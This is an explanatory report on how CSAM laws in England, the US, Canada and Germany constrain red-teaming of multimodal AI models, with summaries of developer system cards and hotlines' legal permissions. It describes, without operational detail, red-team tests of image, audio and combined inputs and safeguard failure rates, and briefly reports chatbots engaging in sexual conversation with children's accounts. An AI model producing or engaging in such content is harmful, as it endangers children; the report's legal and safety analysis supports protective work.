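# Legal permission to handle child sexual abuse material, and what it offers for testing multimodal AI models

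## The offences and why testing can break them

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is images or video of the sexual abuse of a child. The term has largely replaced "child pornography", though American statutes still use the older phrase. In many countries it includes non-photographic images, such as those generated by AI. Child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) is a wider term that also covers text, audio and sexualised depictions outside the legal definition of CSAM. Making or sharing CSAM is a crime almost everywhere, and possessing it is a crime in most countries. A few bodies are allowed to handle it, including police forces and hotlines. Hotlines receive reports of suspected CSAM, assess them, and pass them to police and to the companies hosting the files.

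Most AI developers have no legal permission to handle child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but they have a reason to want it. Many current models are multimodal, which means they accept or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, images and audio. Someone could misuse a model that edits photographs or produces video to make CSAM. Developers usually find out how easily this can be done through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the weakness. Testing for most harms raises few legal problems. For example, a tester can keep a phishing email that a model wrote as a record of the test. But a tester who gets a model to produce CSAM may have committed a serious crime.

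The misuse is already common. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the United Kingdom's hotline, found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, some of them showing children under two, according to its announcement urging the European Union to act. Video has grown faster still. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites an IWF count of AI-generated videos that rose by 26,385% between 2024 and 2025, from 13 to roughly 3,400. The percentage is so large because the 2024 count was so small. The figures cover only images and videos that IWF analysts found and confirmed, so they partly reflect how hard the IWF looked.

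### Five acts a law may forbid

Mai and Heine work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their paper covers CSAM and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent (the "NCII" of its title). It distinguishes five acts that a criminal law may forbid: creating the content, possessing it, distributing it, creating or providing a tool or service that produces it, and creating or providing materials that teach others how to produce it. Each has a rough counterpart in red-team work. The table pairs the coverage that Mai and colleagues describe with an example from testing.

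| Act | What a tester might do | England and Wales | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making material | Cause a model to output an image | Covered | Covered |
| Possessing material | Keep the output in a test log | Covered | Covered, with a constitutional limit in the home |
| Distributing material | Send the output to a colleague | Covered | Covered |
| Supplying a tool | Adapt a model to serve as a test subject | Covered, if the maker intends it to produce CSAM | Not covered |
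| Holding instructions | Write down what made the model fail | Covered, if the record amounts to guidance | Not covered |

Most of the danger lies in the first three rows. The fourth depends largely on purpose. The new English offence of making an image generator covers programs made with the intention of creating CSAM, and not a general-purpose model that turns out to be capable of it. Some American states have gone further than Congress here. Texas forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and Tennessee forbids tools designed for that purpose. Minnesota's law applies to what a service does, and prohibits the owner of a website or program from letting users undress an identifiable person in a picture, whatever the owner's intent in building it. Innocent aims are a much weaker defence under a law of this type.

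The fifth row comes from section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, which Parliament wrote to target manuals for abusers and which now also covers material that helps people create AI-generated imagery. A careful red team's report on how a safeguard failed could resemble such a manual, and it is hard to predict whether a court would treat it as one.

### England and Wales

English law divides images by how much they look like photographs. Section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 forbids taking, making or distributing an indecent photograph of anyone under eighteen, and section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 forbids possessing one. Since 1994 both sections have also covered the "pseudo-photograph", an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. This includes photorealistic AI output, even if the child shown does not exist. If the predominant impression is that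 the person shown is a child, the law treats the image as showing a child, even if some of the physical features are those of an adult.

Drawings, cartoons and AI images that nobody would take for a photograph come under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. The threshold is higher than indecency, which can include an erotic pose. A prohibited image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must either focus on the child's genitals or anal region or show one of a list of sexual acts. If a tester's model drifts from a photographic style to an illustrated one, a different statute therefore applies, but the image may still be illegal. Both statutes concern visual material, so a recording of sound alone is a separate problem.

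The most important word for testing is "make". English courts gave it its ordinary dictionary meaning, to cause something to exist, so a person can make an indecent photograph without taking it. In *R v Bowden* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that a man who downloaded an image had made it, because he had caused a new copy to exist on his own machine. Two years later, in *R v Smith and Jayson*, the same court held that deliberately calling an image up on a screen was also making it, even if the viewer never meant to save it. The prosecution must show that the act was deliberate and that the defendant knew the image was, or was likely to be, an indecent image of a child.

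Generation clearly fits this reading, because the tester's instruction creates an image that did not exist before. The prosecution would also have little difficulty proving knowledge. A red team's test plan records what the testers were trying to get the model to produce, which is fairly good evidence that they knew what was likely to appear.

The offence a prosecutor picks also matters. Making carries up to ten years in prison and possession up to five. A person accused of possessing or distributing a photograph may argue that they had a "legitimate reason", but that defence does not cover making one. So a tester might persuade a jury that they had good cause to keep an image and still be unable to use that defence against a charge of making it. In 2003 Parliament added a defence for people who need to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and one could argue that safety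 testing prevents crime. But Parliament wrote a separate defence for testing in 2026, which suggests that few developers wanted to be the first to try that argument.

Guidance in both England and the United States treats data that a computer can convert into an image as equivalent to the image, so a compressed archive of test results is as unlawful as the pictures in it. Mai and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether the same is true of the model itself. An archive corresponds one-to-one to the pictures inside it, while a model's weights (the numbers set during training) encode a learned function that can produce many pictures or none.

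### The United States

In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech, including pictures, unless it falls into an unprotected category. Two such categories matter here, obscenity and sexual imagery made with real children. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest, taken as a whole and by community standards; shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect sexual imagery made with real children, whether or not it is obscene, because of the harm to those children. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to punish people for possessing such images even at home.

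In 1996 Congress tried to extend the ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned, as Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024), that the ban on real CSAM rests on the injury to children in its production, and that making a wholly virtual image injures no child. The government also argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children or be moved by them to commit abuse, that virtual images belonged to the same market as real ones, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove a picture showed an actual child as the technology improved. The majority rejected all of these arguments, the last because the state may not ban protected speech to suppress unprotected speech.

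Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from", meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude the picture showed an actual minor. The Act also created a new offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, covering obscene depictions of minors whether or not the minor exists. Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see how the new wording differs from the wording the Court had struck down, and as of early 2024 she knew of no court that had ruled on its constitutionality. She thinks the obscenity offence is more likely to be constitutional, though prosecutors had seldom used it. Her search in December 2023 found 138 federal decisions citing it, compared with 7,475 citing the main CSAM statute.

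Federal law therefore covers images of real children, digital images indistinguishable from such images, images altered to show an identifiable child, and obscene depictions of children who may not exist. Current image models are most likely to produce the indistinguishable images, and the ban on those has the weakest constitutional basis.

*United States v. Anderegg* is the case that has tested the obscenity offence against modern AI. Prosecutors charged a Wisconsin software engineer with producing obscene AI-generated images of children, distributing them, transferring them to a minor and possessing them, but conceded that the images showed no actual child. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a person for merely having obscene material at home. The government appealed, and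 on August 25, 2026 a three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously affirmed the dismissal.

Judge Lee (2026) wrote the panel's August judgment in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, the latest appellate ruling in the case. The government had argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the computer and the software had travelled in interstate commerce. The panel replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly done so too. The Supreme Court had already rejected the government's remaining arguments in 2002, which concerned grooming, the normalising of abuse, the market for real CSAM and the difficulty of proof, and the panel did not think it could accept them merely because the technology had changed. The panel plainly had misgivings, and in a separate opinion, which one colleague joined, Lee asked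 the Supreme Court for fresh guidance. Lee raised a point that was not before the Court in 2002, which is that researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators, so demand for virtual images may feed demand for real ones. The American child-protection group PACT (2026), in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, makes a similar point about training data and wants the Court to revisit its 2002 decision.

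*Anderegg* offers testers very little. It protects only private possession in the home, which does not cover a company's servers, and the charges of production and distribution stand. A tester also cannot know beforehand that a model's output will be purely virtual. It might reproduce the face of a child in the training data, and Mai and colleagues report that there is no settled way to decide whether a generated face is identifiably a real person's. Similarity scores produce false matches, including pairs of faces that human reviewers did not find similar. Obscenity is no easier to screen for, since it depends on context and community standards, so the tester will already possess an image before anyone can say which category it belongs to.

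Britain lacks even this narrow protection. Gullon-Scott (2026) observes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* that the constitutional structure behind the US ruling has no real counterpart there.

### Why a good motive does not excuse the tester

The image offences require that a person acted deliberately and knew roughly what the material was, but they generally do not require a bad motive. Pfefferkorn describes knowing possession of photographic CSAM in the United States as tantamount to a strict liability offence, meaning that the prosecution need not show a guilty purpose.

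A journalistic or research purpose does not guarantee a defence. Larry Matthews, an American radio journalist, said that he had sent and received images while researching a story about the trade. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect him and upheld his conviction. In England, *Atkins v DPP* (2000) concerned a university lecturer who said that his downloads were research. The judges accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason for possession, but left the trial court to decide on the facts. They told trial courts to treat such claims with some scepticism, and suggested asking whether the researcher really had no alternative to holding the material. An AI developer would face the same question, which is harder to answer if a lawful substitute would have worked nearly as well.

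A company deciding whether to run a test has to go by the law as it stands, and its employees would bear the risk personally, though it is hard to imagine a prosecutor charging a safety team that destroyed or reported what it found. Mai and colleagues found no exemption in American law for testing whether a model can produce CSAM. The English testing defence had been enacted but was not yet operating when they wrote in November 2026.

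### Four kinds of legal protection

Where the law does protect people who handle CSAM for good reasons, it does so in ways that leave them in quite different positions.

Conduct covered by an exemption is not an offence. In Germany, for instance, the offence of possession does not apply to acts that serve solely to carry out lawful official or professional duties. A company's lawyers can settle whether an exemption applies before the work begins.

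A defence leaves the offence in place but gives the accused a ground for acquittal, which they must raise and often prove. In England, for example, a person charged with possessing an indecent photograph has a defence if they prove a legitimate reason for having it. Police may still arrest that person and seize the computers, and if the case goes to trial, the jury decides whether the reason was good enough.

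An immunity bars civil claims or criminal charges over specified conduct. American platforms have one for the reports of CSAM that they must send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the country's clearing house for such reports. This protection can be very strong, but the ordinary law still applies to anything a platform does beyond the specified conduct.

A prosecutor's promise not to charge does not change the offence. For example, the Crown Prosecution Service and British police chiefs have a memorandum that reassures people who handle images to combat abuse, including the IWF's analysts. Officials can make such a promise quickly because it needs no legislation, but their successors can withdraw it just as quickly, and it does not bind prosecutors in other countries.

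## What testing image and audio inputs would involve

How these laws apply to a test depends on whether the prohibited material is an input to the model or an output. A developer testing whether a model recognises an abuse photograph must already have the photograph. Testing whether the model will produce one can begin with only lawful material, and the developer makes something unlawful only if the safeguards fail. Audio complicates this because several countries define CSAM as visual material.

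The table sorts the main tests by what the tester supplies, what the model returns, and whether anyone has to hold prohibited material or might create it.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | Prohibited material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a known abuse image | Confirmed CSAM | A refusal, a warning flag or a written description | Held |
| Altering a photograph of a child | A lawful photograph and an instruction | A refusal or an altered picture | Created if safeguards fail |
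| Generating from text | A written instruction | A refusal, an image or a video | Created if safeguards fail |
| Recognising recorded abuse | A sound recording | A refusal, a warning flag or a transcript | Held, where the law covers sound |
| Answering a child's voice | Ordinary or synthetic speech | A spoken or written reply | Usually neither |
| Handling coercive speech | A scripted recording | A refusal, a warning flag or a reply | Usually neither |
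| Imitating a child's voice | An instruction | A refusal or synthetic speech | Created if safeguards fail, where the law covers sound |
| Combining inputs | For example, a lawful photograph and a spoken instruction | Text, sound or pictures | Depends on the output |

### Image tests

Many chatbots accept pictures, so a user can upload CSAM and ask the model to describe or edit it. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, on text, images and audio in real time, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). To measure such a classifier's accuracy, a tester needs confirmed CSAM to count the misses and innocent pictures of children to count the false alarms. Any developer can assemble the innocent pictures, but it is a crime for almost all developers to hold CSAM.

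Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that, for the same reason, no standard set of CSAM exists for evaluating models. They add that a company may sometimes be able to compute embeddings (numerical summaries) of abuse images found on its own platform and use those embeddings to train a detector. The company would have to work with a hotline or the police to access the images directly.

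A recognition test normally produces a few words or a score, so it creates no new image. But the model still has to receive an existing one. If the model runs on the developer's servers, whoever sends the image is distributing it and the developer then possesses it, even if the sender works for a hotline.

Testing an image editor starts from an ordinary photograph. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes "morphed" images, which people make by running an innocuous picture of a real child through an AI tool. If a model fails a test that uses such a picture, nobody can argue that the child in the output does not exist. Research on defences faces the same difficulty. Some researchers make tiny changes to photographs so that editing software will fail on them, but Kale and colleagues note that checking whether this protects a child's picture from "nudification"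 means attempting to make the image it should prevent.

Testing generation from text requires no input image. Developers still need to do it when the training data contained no CSAM, because a model can combine things it learned separately, such as what children look like and what adult nudity looks like. Yet because of the legal risk, developers report either testing lawful stand-ins or avoiding the subject. Kale and colleagues also describe the assessment of text-to-video models as broadly unexplored, even though the IWF's count of AI-generated videos has grown quickly.

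A tester may be criminally liable even if the model refuses, because the main federal CSAM statute punishes attempts as well as completed offences. A tester who hoped for a refusal could argue that they never intended to make anything, but few would want to rely on that argument. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) urges American states to make it clear that trying to produce CSAM through prompts is a crime even when a safeguard blocks the output. It also asks them for a safe harbour, a rule protecting good-faith safety work, that would cover red-teaming. Without that protection, a stricter law on attempts could apply to a tester even when the model refused.

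Generating CSAM in a test is a legal problem even if the system blocks the picture from the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a system in which a language model screens the request, and a second model examines the text and any uploaded picture, then checks the finished image before the user sees it. Stopping a picture at that last check counts as a success in a test of violent images, but in a CSAM test, the tester has already caused an illegal image to exist on the company's computers.

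OpenAI tested the system with prompts meant to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, one of its two new models produced harmless pictures for 10.4% of the prompts, the checks blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% produced a forbidden picture that got through. These percentages are consistent with one failure in 193 prompts. They do not separate requests blocked before generation from pictures blocked after it. In a CSAM test, blocking the request before generation would keep the test lawful, but generating a picture would make it unlawful even if the picture were then blocked.

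Holding CSAM and generating it also require different permissions. Kale and colleagues, who mainly describe the legal position in the US, say that hotlines may hold CSAM and train software on it but may not generate it, and that only the police may do all three. If so, a hotline could run a recognition test for a developer but not a generation test.

### Sound and combined inputs

A model that accepts audio might receive a recording of abuse, perhaps with a request to transcribe it. Most such recordings come from videos, so even where a sound file alone is lawful, someone has to possess the video to extract the sound.

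Tests with a child's voice are much easier to arrange. They check whether the model recognizes that the speaker seems to be a child and then avoids sexual conversation. Testers could use synthetic voices, or recordings of children reading harmless sentences with their parents' consent. Kale and colleagues mention chatbots that used celebrity voices for sexual conversations with children's accounts, so the danger is real, but they leave the technical problems of sound and text to future work.

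One example of coercive speech is an adult threatening a child to obtain pictures. A tester can ask whether a model recognises the threat, or whether it would help someone make one. Actors can record scripted threats for these tests. The English offence of sexual communication with a child requires an actual child under sixteen, so it doesn't cover a scripted exchange between adults, or between an adult and a machine. The model's output needs more care, because if it answers with sexualised speech in a child's voice, the tester has a sound file that some countries prohibit.

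Combined inputs matter because each part may be harmless by itself. A holiday photograph is lawful, and so is an instruction to remove somebody's coat, but a model has to judge the two together. OpenAI's image system analyses uploaded pictures and prompts jointly for this reason. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that in 2025 analysts found companion sites already offering explicit conversations with simulated child characters, and that these sites could generate criminal images alongside the chat. Separate tests of the chatbot and the image generator might miss how one leads to the other. Text, images and audio can go into a model in seven combinations, counting each alone, and a thorough tester would have to try them all.

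### Which laws reach sound alone

In US federal law, section 2256 of title 18 defines child pornography as a "visual depiction", which does not include a recording of sound alone. The separate offence of obscene depictions of minors is also limited to visual material. Sound can still be obscene, and section 1465 covers recordings and other articles "capable of producing sound", but it applies to people who transport obscene matter or produce it to distribute. A tester who made an obscene recording and kept it would be outside that section, though sending the file to a contractor in another state could bring them within it.

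Canada's law goes furthest. Section 163.1 of its Criminal Code covers any audio recording whose dominant characteristic is the description, presentation or representation, for a sexual purpose, of unlawful sexual activity with a person under eighteen. It also covers recordings that advocate or counsel such activity, and has similar provisions for writing. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada read "person" in this section to include imaginary people, so a recording that uses a synthetic voice would probably be covered. Possession is an offence, so the test log could be illegal even if nobody outside the team heard it.

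German law covers sound because section 11(3) of the Criminal Code defines "content" to include anything on sound or image carriers, in data storage or in writing, as well as material transmitted without being stored. Section 184b uses the term in its child pornography offences, which concern children under fourteen, and section 184c does the same for those aged fourteen to seventeen. The main possession offence is narrower than the distribution offence because it applies only to content that reproduces an actual or realistic event. A recording of real abuse clearly qualifies, a convincing synthetic recording might, and a written story is unlikely to.

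English obscenity law covers sound recordings, although the image offences do not apply to sound alone. Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, "any sound record" is obscene if it tends to deprave and corrupt the people likely to hear it. The Act punishes those who publish such a recording or hold it for publication for gain, so a recording that a tester makes and keeps is outside the Act. Handing it to a colleague may count as publication, but a prosecutor would have to show that the colleague was open to corruption. In *R v Clayton and Halsey* (1963), the court quashed convictions for publishing obscene photographs to police officers whose experience had hardened them to such material, and a lawyer might argue the same about an experienced safety team.

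Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 forbids sending any message "or other matter" that is grossly offensive, indecent, obscene or menacing over a public electronic communications network, regardless of the audience. Uploading a recording to a rented server over the internet could arguably count as sending it. The offence is much less serious than making CSAM, with a maximum sentence of six months in prison. The manuals offence in the Serious Crime Act covers anything in which a person records information, so it includes recordings of spoken instructions for abusing children.

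A tester in Toronto could therefore commit an offence by holding a synthetic recording that a tester in London could probably keep in a private log. A company with testers in both cities would have to design its testing to comply with Canadian law, or keep its Canadian staff away from the files.

### Why red-teaming differs from reviewing reports

Online platforms already employ people who see CSAM at work, which raises the question of why red-teamers cannot work on the same terms. A moderator looks at a file that a user has uploaded, decides whether it appears to be CSAM, removes it and reports it. Often nobody at the company looks at the file. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) explains that software compares a short code computed from the image with codes for confirmed CSAM, and can send the report automatically. In both cases, the file existed before the company dealt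 with it.

A red team creates new material, and automation lets it make many thousands of attempts. OpenAI found a failure rate of about half a percent for sexual images, which would give roughly 50 pictures in 10,000 attempts. A model might do better on requests involving children, but only a test could establish that. The 50 failures are useful information if the pictures show adults, but they may be 50 separate offences if the pictures show children.

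Testers also need to keep records so that they can grade outputs, have someone else check the grades, and compare one version of a model with the next. OpenAI uses jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds to check new models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A company can store most kinds of harmful output, but a stored output that contains CSAM is itself contraband. If a team deletes the output and keeps only a score, it cannot regrade the result when its criteria change.

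The work usually also involves outsiders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company finds workers through data-work platforms, including some for adversarial testing. A worker who received an illegal file would be subject to the possession laws of the country where they live. Cloud hosting puts the files on another company's machines, sometimes in another country. Backup software may copy them automatically, and the provider may have its own duty to report what it finds.

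Testing starts again with each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes three rounds of red-teaming before the launch of the GPT-Live voice models, one early on and two more as the company improved the safeguards. The first round took place before the models had any safety training, and the testers worked without the product's outer layer of safeguards. Testing at that stage reveals the most about what a model can do, but the model is also most likely to produce something illegal then. Permission for a single supervised exercise would therefore be of limited use to a company that tests repeatedly.

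Relying on an authorised outsider also takes time. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, depends on partners who are legally allowed to store and review CSAM. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), one of Thorn's senior engineers says this limits how fast it can work. When a Thorn model does badly, the engineers have to wait for the partner to tell them what went wrong.

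### What developers say they do

Developers publish little about child-safety tests, perhaps because a detailed account could be read as admitting a crime. The best independent evidence comes from Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and their Stanford colleagues, who interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* gives as one of its main findings that legal risk is hindering CSAM red-teaming at mainstream AI companies. Only eight of the 52 worked for online platforms, a group that included AI companies, and the researchers could not secure an interview with any firm that sells red-teaming services. The finding is plausible, but it rests on few people and doesn't show how many companies test despite the risk.

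In July 2026, the Tech Coalition, a group of technology companies that work together against online child sexual exploitation, published *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*. The guide recommends testing only content, behaviour and scenarios that are lawful in themselves, with help from child-safety specialists and lawyers. It acknowledges that the legal constraints "limit what testing can reveal". It also suggests using people to find new weaknesses and automated tests to measure how common they are, and repeating the work when a model or product changes materially.

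A model can produce illegal output even when nobody sought it, and the guide tells companies to decide beforehand how they will respond. The coalition has also written a standard template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to the American clearing house, which suggests that such output does occur. The template includes a way to mark material that came from red-teaming, so the recipient knows that the report concerns a test and has no typical suspect or victim.

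Much of Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* is about how outsiders should read test results. Five hundred harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a much higher failure rate than 500 in 10 million, and a rising count may only show that the testers have improved. This is sensible, though the coalition's member companies pay for its work and have an obvious interest in readers being less concerned about failures. Companies should therefore publish the context for their figures. The guide advises them to separate red-team findings from material that users produced, and to explain what scale of model update triggers a new evaluation.

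The companies' own statements are mostly brief. Meta (2024) said it conducted extensive red-teaming with experts in areas such as child exploitation, but did not describe the tests. In 2025 an Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, a wider term that includes text. Anthropic's Claude models accept images but output only text, so a developer testing them would mainly want to know what they write and whether they recognise abuse in an image.

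Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes child-safety evaluations, but its summary covers harmful requests in general and gives no separate result for images of children. In an earlier card, for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported "room for improvement in some areas of child safety" and said that updates to the standing instructions for its claude.ai service had largely fixed this. Those updates protect claude.ai users, but not necessarily people who use the model through another company's product.

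OpenAI reports tests of both sound and images. For GPT-Live, internal and external red-teamers tested a category called "child-coded voice", along with categories such as impersonation and self-harm. OpenAI does not explain in the system card whether the phrase means a user who sounds like a child or a model that speaks like one, and it gives no separate result for the category. OpenAI also tested the models with recordings from users who had agreed to share them and with synthetic speech written to cover difficult cases. A tester could use synthetic speech to test child safety without recording any child.

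OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes evaluations that combine text and images in forbidden requests and measure whether the model's response is safe. The card also has a section on users under eighteen, but those tests measure whether the model treats teenagers appropriately, not whether an adult can use it to exploit them. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 mentions several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories "around minors" but gives no figures for them. Its published table has a row for sexual content but none for sexual content involving children.

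In its April 2026 proposals, OpenAI also asks federal policymakers for "clear protections for good-faith image-based red teaming", in cooperation with the Department of Justice. OpenAI therefore seems to think the existing protection for image tests is not clear enough.

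## How hotlines are permitted to handle abuse material

Hotline analysts open, copy and grade CSAM every working day. The IWF alone assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained CSAM or led to it, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Legislators and prosecutors designed the analysts' legal protection mainly for people who come across existing images and pass them to the police. Whether that protection could also cover testing an AI model depends on its details, which differ between hotlines.

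### The Internet Watch Foundation

The internet industry founded the IWF in 1996, and it became an independent charity in 2005. It works closely with the police but is not a statutory body. *Independent Inspection Report 2019* (Hedley, Humphreys and colleagues, 2019) described the hotline's work as "essentially unlawful" apart from one statutory defence. Mark Hedley, a retired High Court judge, chaired the inspection.

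Parliament created the defence because *R v Bowden* treated downloading an image as making it, which meant that police officers committed the offence whenever they copied a suspect's disk, as the IWF's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content* explains. Section 46 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 added section 1B to the Protection of Children Act 1978. Under section 1B, a person who makes an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph is not guilty if they prove that making it was necessary for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. Members of the Security Service and of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, have their own versions of the defence, which apply when making the image was necessary for their service's functions.

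The defence covers only making an image, so an analyst who stores one or sends it to the police has to rely on the separate "legitimate reason" defence. Making the image must also have been necessary, not just useful. The accused has to prove the defence on the balance of probabilities. Hedley and colleagues were uncomfortable with that burden, but thought it might be inevitable unless the IWF became a statutory body, which it had no ambition to do.

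A charity would struggle to recruit analysts if their only protection were a defence that would probably succeed at trial. Prosecutors and police chiefs have therefore agreed when they will accept the defence. The Director of Public Prosecutions and a senior police officer signed the CPS's *Memorandum of Understanding* in November 2022. If someone meets its conditions, prosecuting them is "highly unlikely" to be in the public interest.

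Anyone who knowingly made a copy of an image must show that they had an identified role or duty that required it, such as responding to a complaint or investigating misuse of a network. Prosecutors also consider how quickly the person reported the image and to whom, how securely they stored it, and whether they made more copies than the job needed. Someone reporting an image on a website, for example, has no need to examine the rest of the site. Large organisations should have written procedures, while a small one may only need to show what it did and why. Each employee is individually responsible for acting in good faith. People who look for this material without a legitimate duty can be prosecuted, even if they intend to help the public.

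The memorandum recognises the IWF as a body that may receive reports of illegal content and search for it. The IWF may keep as many images as it needs for its work, for up to two years. The listed uses are training industry staff who deal with CSAM, computing hashes (short codes that identify copies of an image), and training the IWF's own classifiers. The list is not exhaustive, so other uses may be acceptable.

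The two-year limit would complicate using the IWF's files as a fixed test set. A developer comparing a new model with one from three years earlier would want to test both on the same images. The IWF would have had to delete its copies by then, although the police might still have theirs.

Organisations that want more certainty can ask for written authorisation in advance. An officer acting for a chief officer or for the National Crime Agency can authorise particular work, and the police will not investigate people who keep to the terms. The work must be done to prevent, detect or investigate an offence under the 1978 Act, to stop someone committing an offence involving indecent images, or to preserve evidence. A developer could argue that testing a model prevents such offences, although the memorandum does not mention generative AI and its guidance is about dealing with images that people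 find or receive.

The IWF's role has continued to grow through agreements. In November 2025 it signed another memorandum, which covers how it can assist Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. Ofcom (2026) announced the memorandum the following January.

### The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a private nonprofit, but its position is closer to that of a public body. It receives an annual federal grant for work that Congress lists in the U.S. Code's *Duties and functions of the Administrator*. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, through which platforms and the public report child sexual exploitation, and makes the reports available to the police. It also runs a programme that helps the police identify children in abuse images.

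Section 2258D of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2022) gives NCMEC and its staff immunity from civil claims and criminal charges over its CyberTipline functions and its efforts to identify victims. An American analyst therefore does not have to prove a good reason for handling an image, although a British analyst in principle might.

NCMEC loses the immunity if it commits intentional misconduct, acts with malice, recklessly disregards a substantial risk of injury, or acts for a purpose unrelated to its statutory functions. The immunity does not cover ordinary business activities, including personnel management, so employees can apparently sue over how NCMEC treats them. NCMEC must give as few employees as possible access to the images in platforms' reports, and must permanently destroy an image when a law enforcement agency tells it to.

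In May 2024 Congress extended protection to NCMEC's contractors through the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act. The provision is in section 2258B, alongside the immunity for companies that report CSAM. It covers vendors that NCMEC retains and designates to support its CyberTipline and victim identification work. Their protection is weaker than NCMEC's because a vendor can lose it through negligence.

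Vendors must also follow the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, minimize the number of employees with access to the material, and use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent to store and transfer it. An independent auditor must check their security every year, and they must promptly fix any problems the auditor finds. Congress could attach similar conditions to a permission for AI testing, since it has already accepted that a private company can meet them.

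Mithani reported in 2025 that NCMEC was the only group the federal government had authorised to handle CSAM. That is a fair summary, though it omits the police and NCMEC's vendors.

NCMEC's ties to the government also restrict what it can do. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of an email's four attachments to known CSAM, and AOL had forwarded the email to NCMEC. An analyst there opened the email and all the attachments. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity, or at least the government's agent, and that opening the email was a search under the Fourth Amendment. As a result, NCMEC can lawfully hold a file that it needs a warrant to open, if nobody at the platform looked at the file first.

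### Canada and the INHOPE network

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, runs Canada's hotline, Cybertip.ca. A 2011 federal law requires internet companies to report web addresses where CSAM may be available to the public, but not to send the files themselves. Regulations designate the Centre to receive these reports. When its analysts open the images, the Centre probably relies on the Criminal Code's general defence for acts that have a legitimate purpose, such as the administration of justice, and pose no undue risk of harm to children.

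Many hotlines belong to an international association called INHOPE, whose *Annual Report* gives figures for 57 member hotlines in 52 countries. Their legal positions vary. Hungary's hotline is part of the National Media and Infocommunications Authority (NMHH), a state body that describes INHOPE's work in *A record number of two and a half million URLs* (2025). The IWF, by contrast, rejected becoming part of the state.

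Ireland's law exempts people who possess CSAM to prevent, investigate or prosecute CSAM offences, and its hotline cooperates with the national police. The exemption is relevant to only part of the hotline's work, since the Irish Internet Hotline's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also covers financial scams, racism and the abuse of intimate images.

Other members are charities or industry bodies that depend heavily on an understanding with their national police. These agreements are feasible because the police want the hotline's reports and can see how it works. An AI company would find such an agreement harder to get, because it would be asking the police to tolerate new images but could not promise any new suspects.

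### From report to deletion

The IWF's *Inspection Report 2022* (2022) describes in detail how the British hotline handles a report. The process starts when a member of the public sends in a web address or an analyst finds one. The analysts' own searches were far more productive than public reports, which led to only about 12% of the CSAM on which the IWF could act but took up a much larger share of the assessment work.

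The analyst opens the material and decides whether it shows a child and whether it is criminal. Age is usually obvious before puberty and often very hard to judge afterwards. In 2019 analysts had to get a second opinion if the person might be fourteen or older. They generally took no action if the person looked over fifteen, unless there was other evidence of age. By 2022 facial recognition and better knowledge of children who appear repeatedly had made some of these decisions easier.

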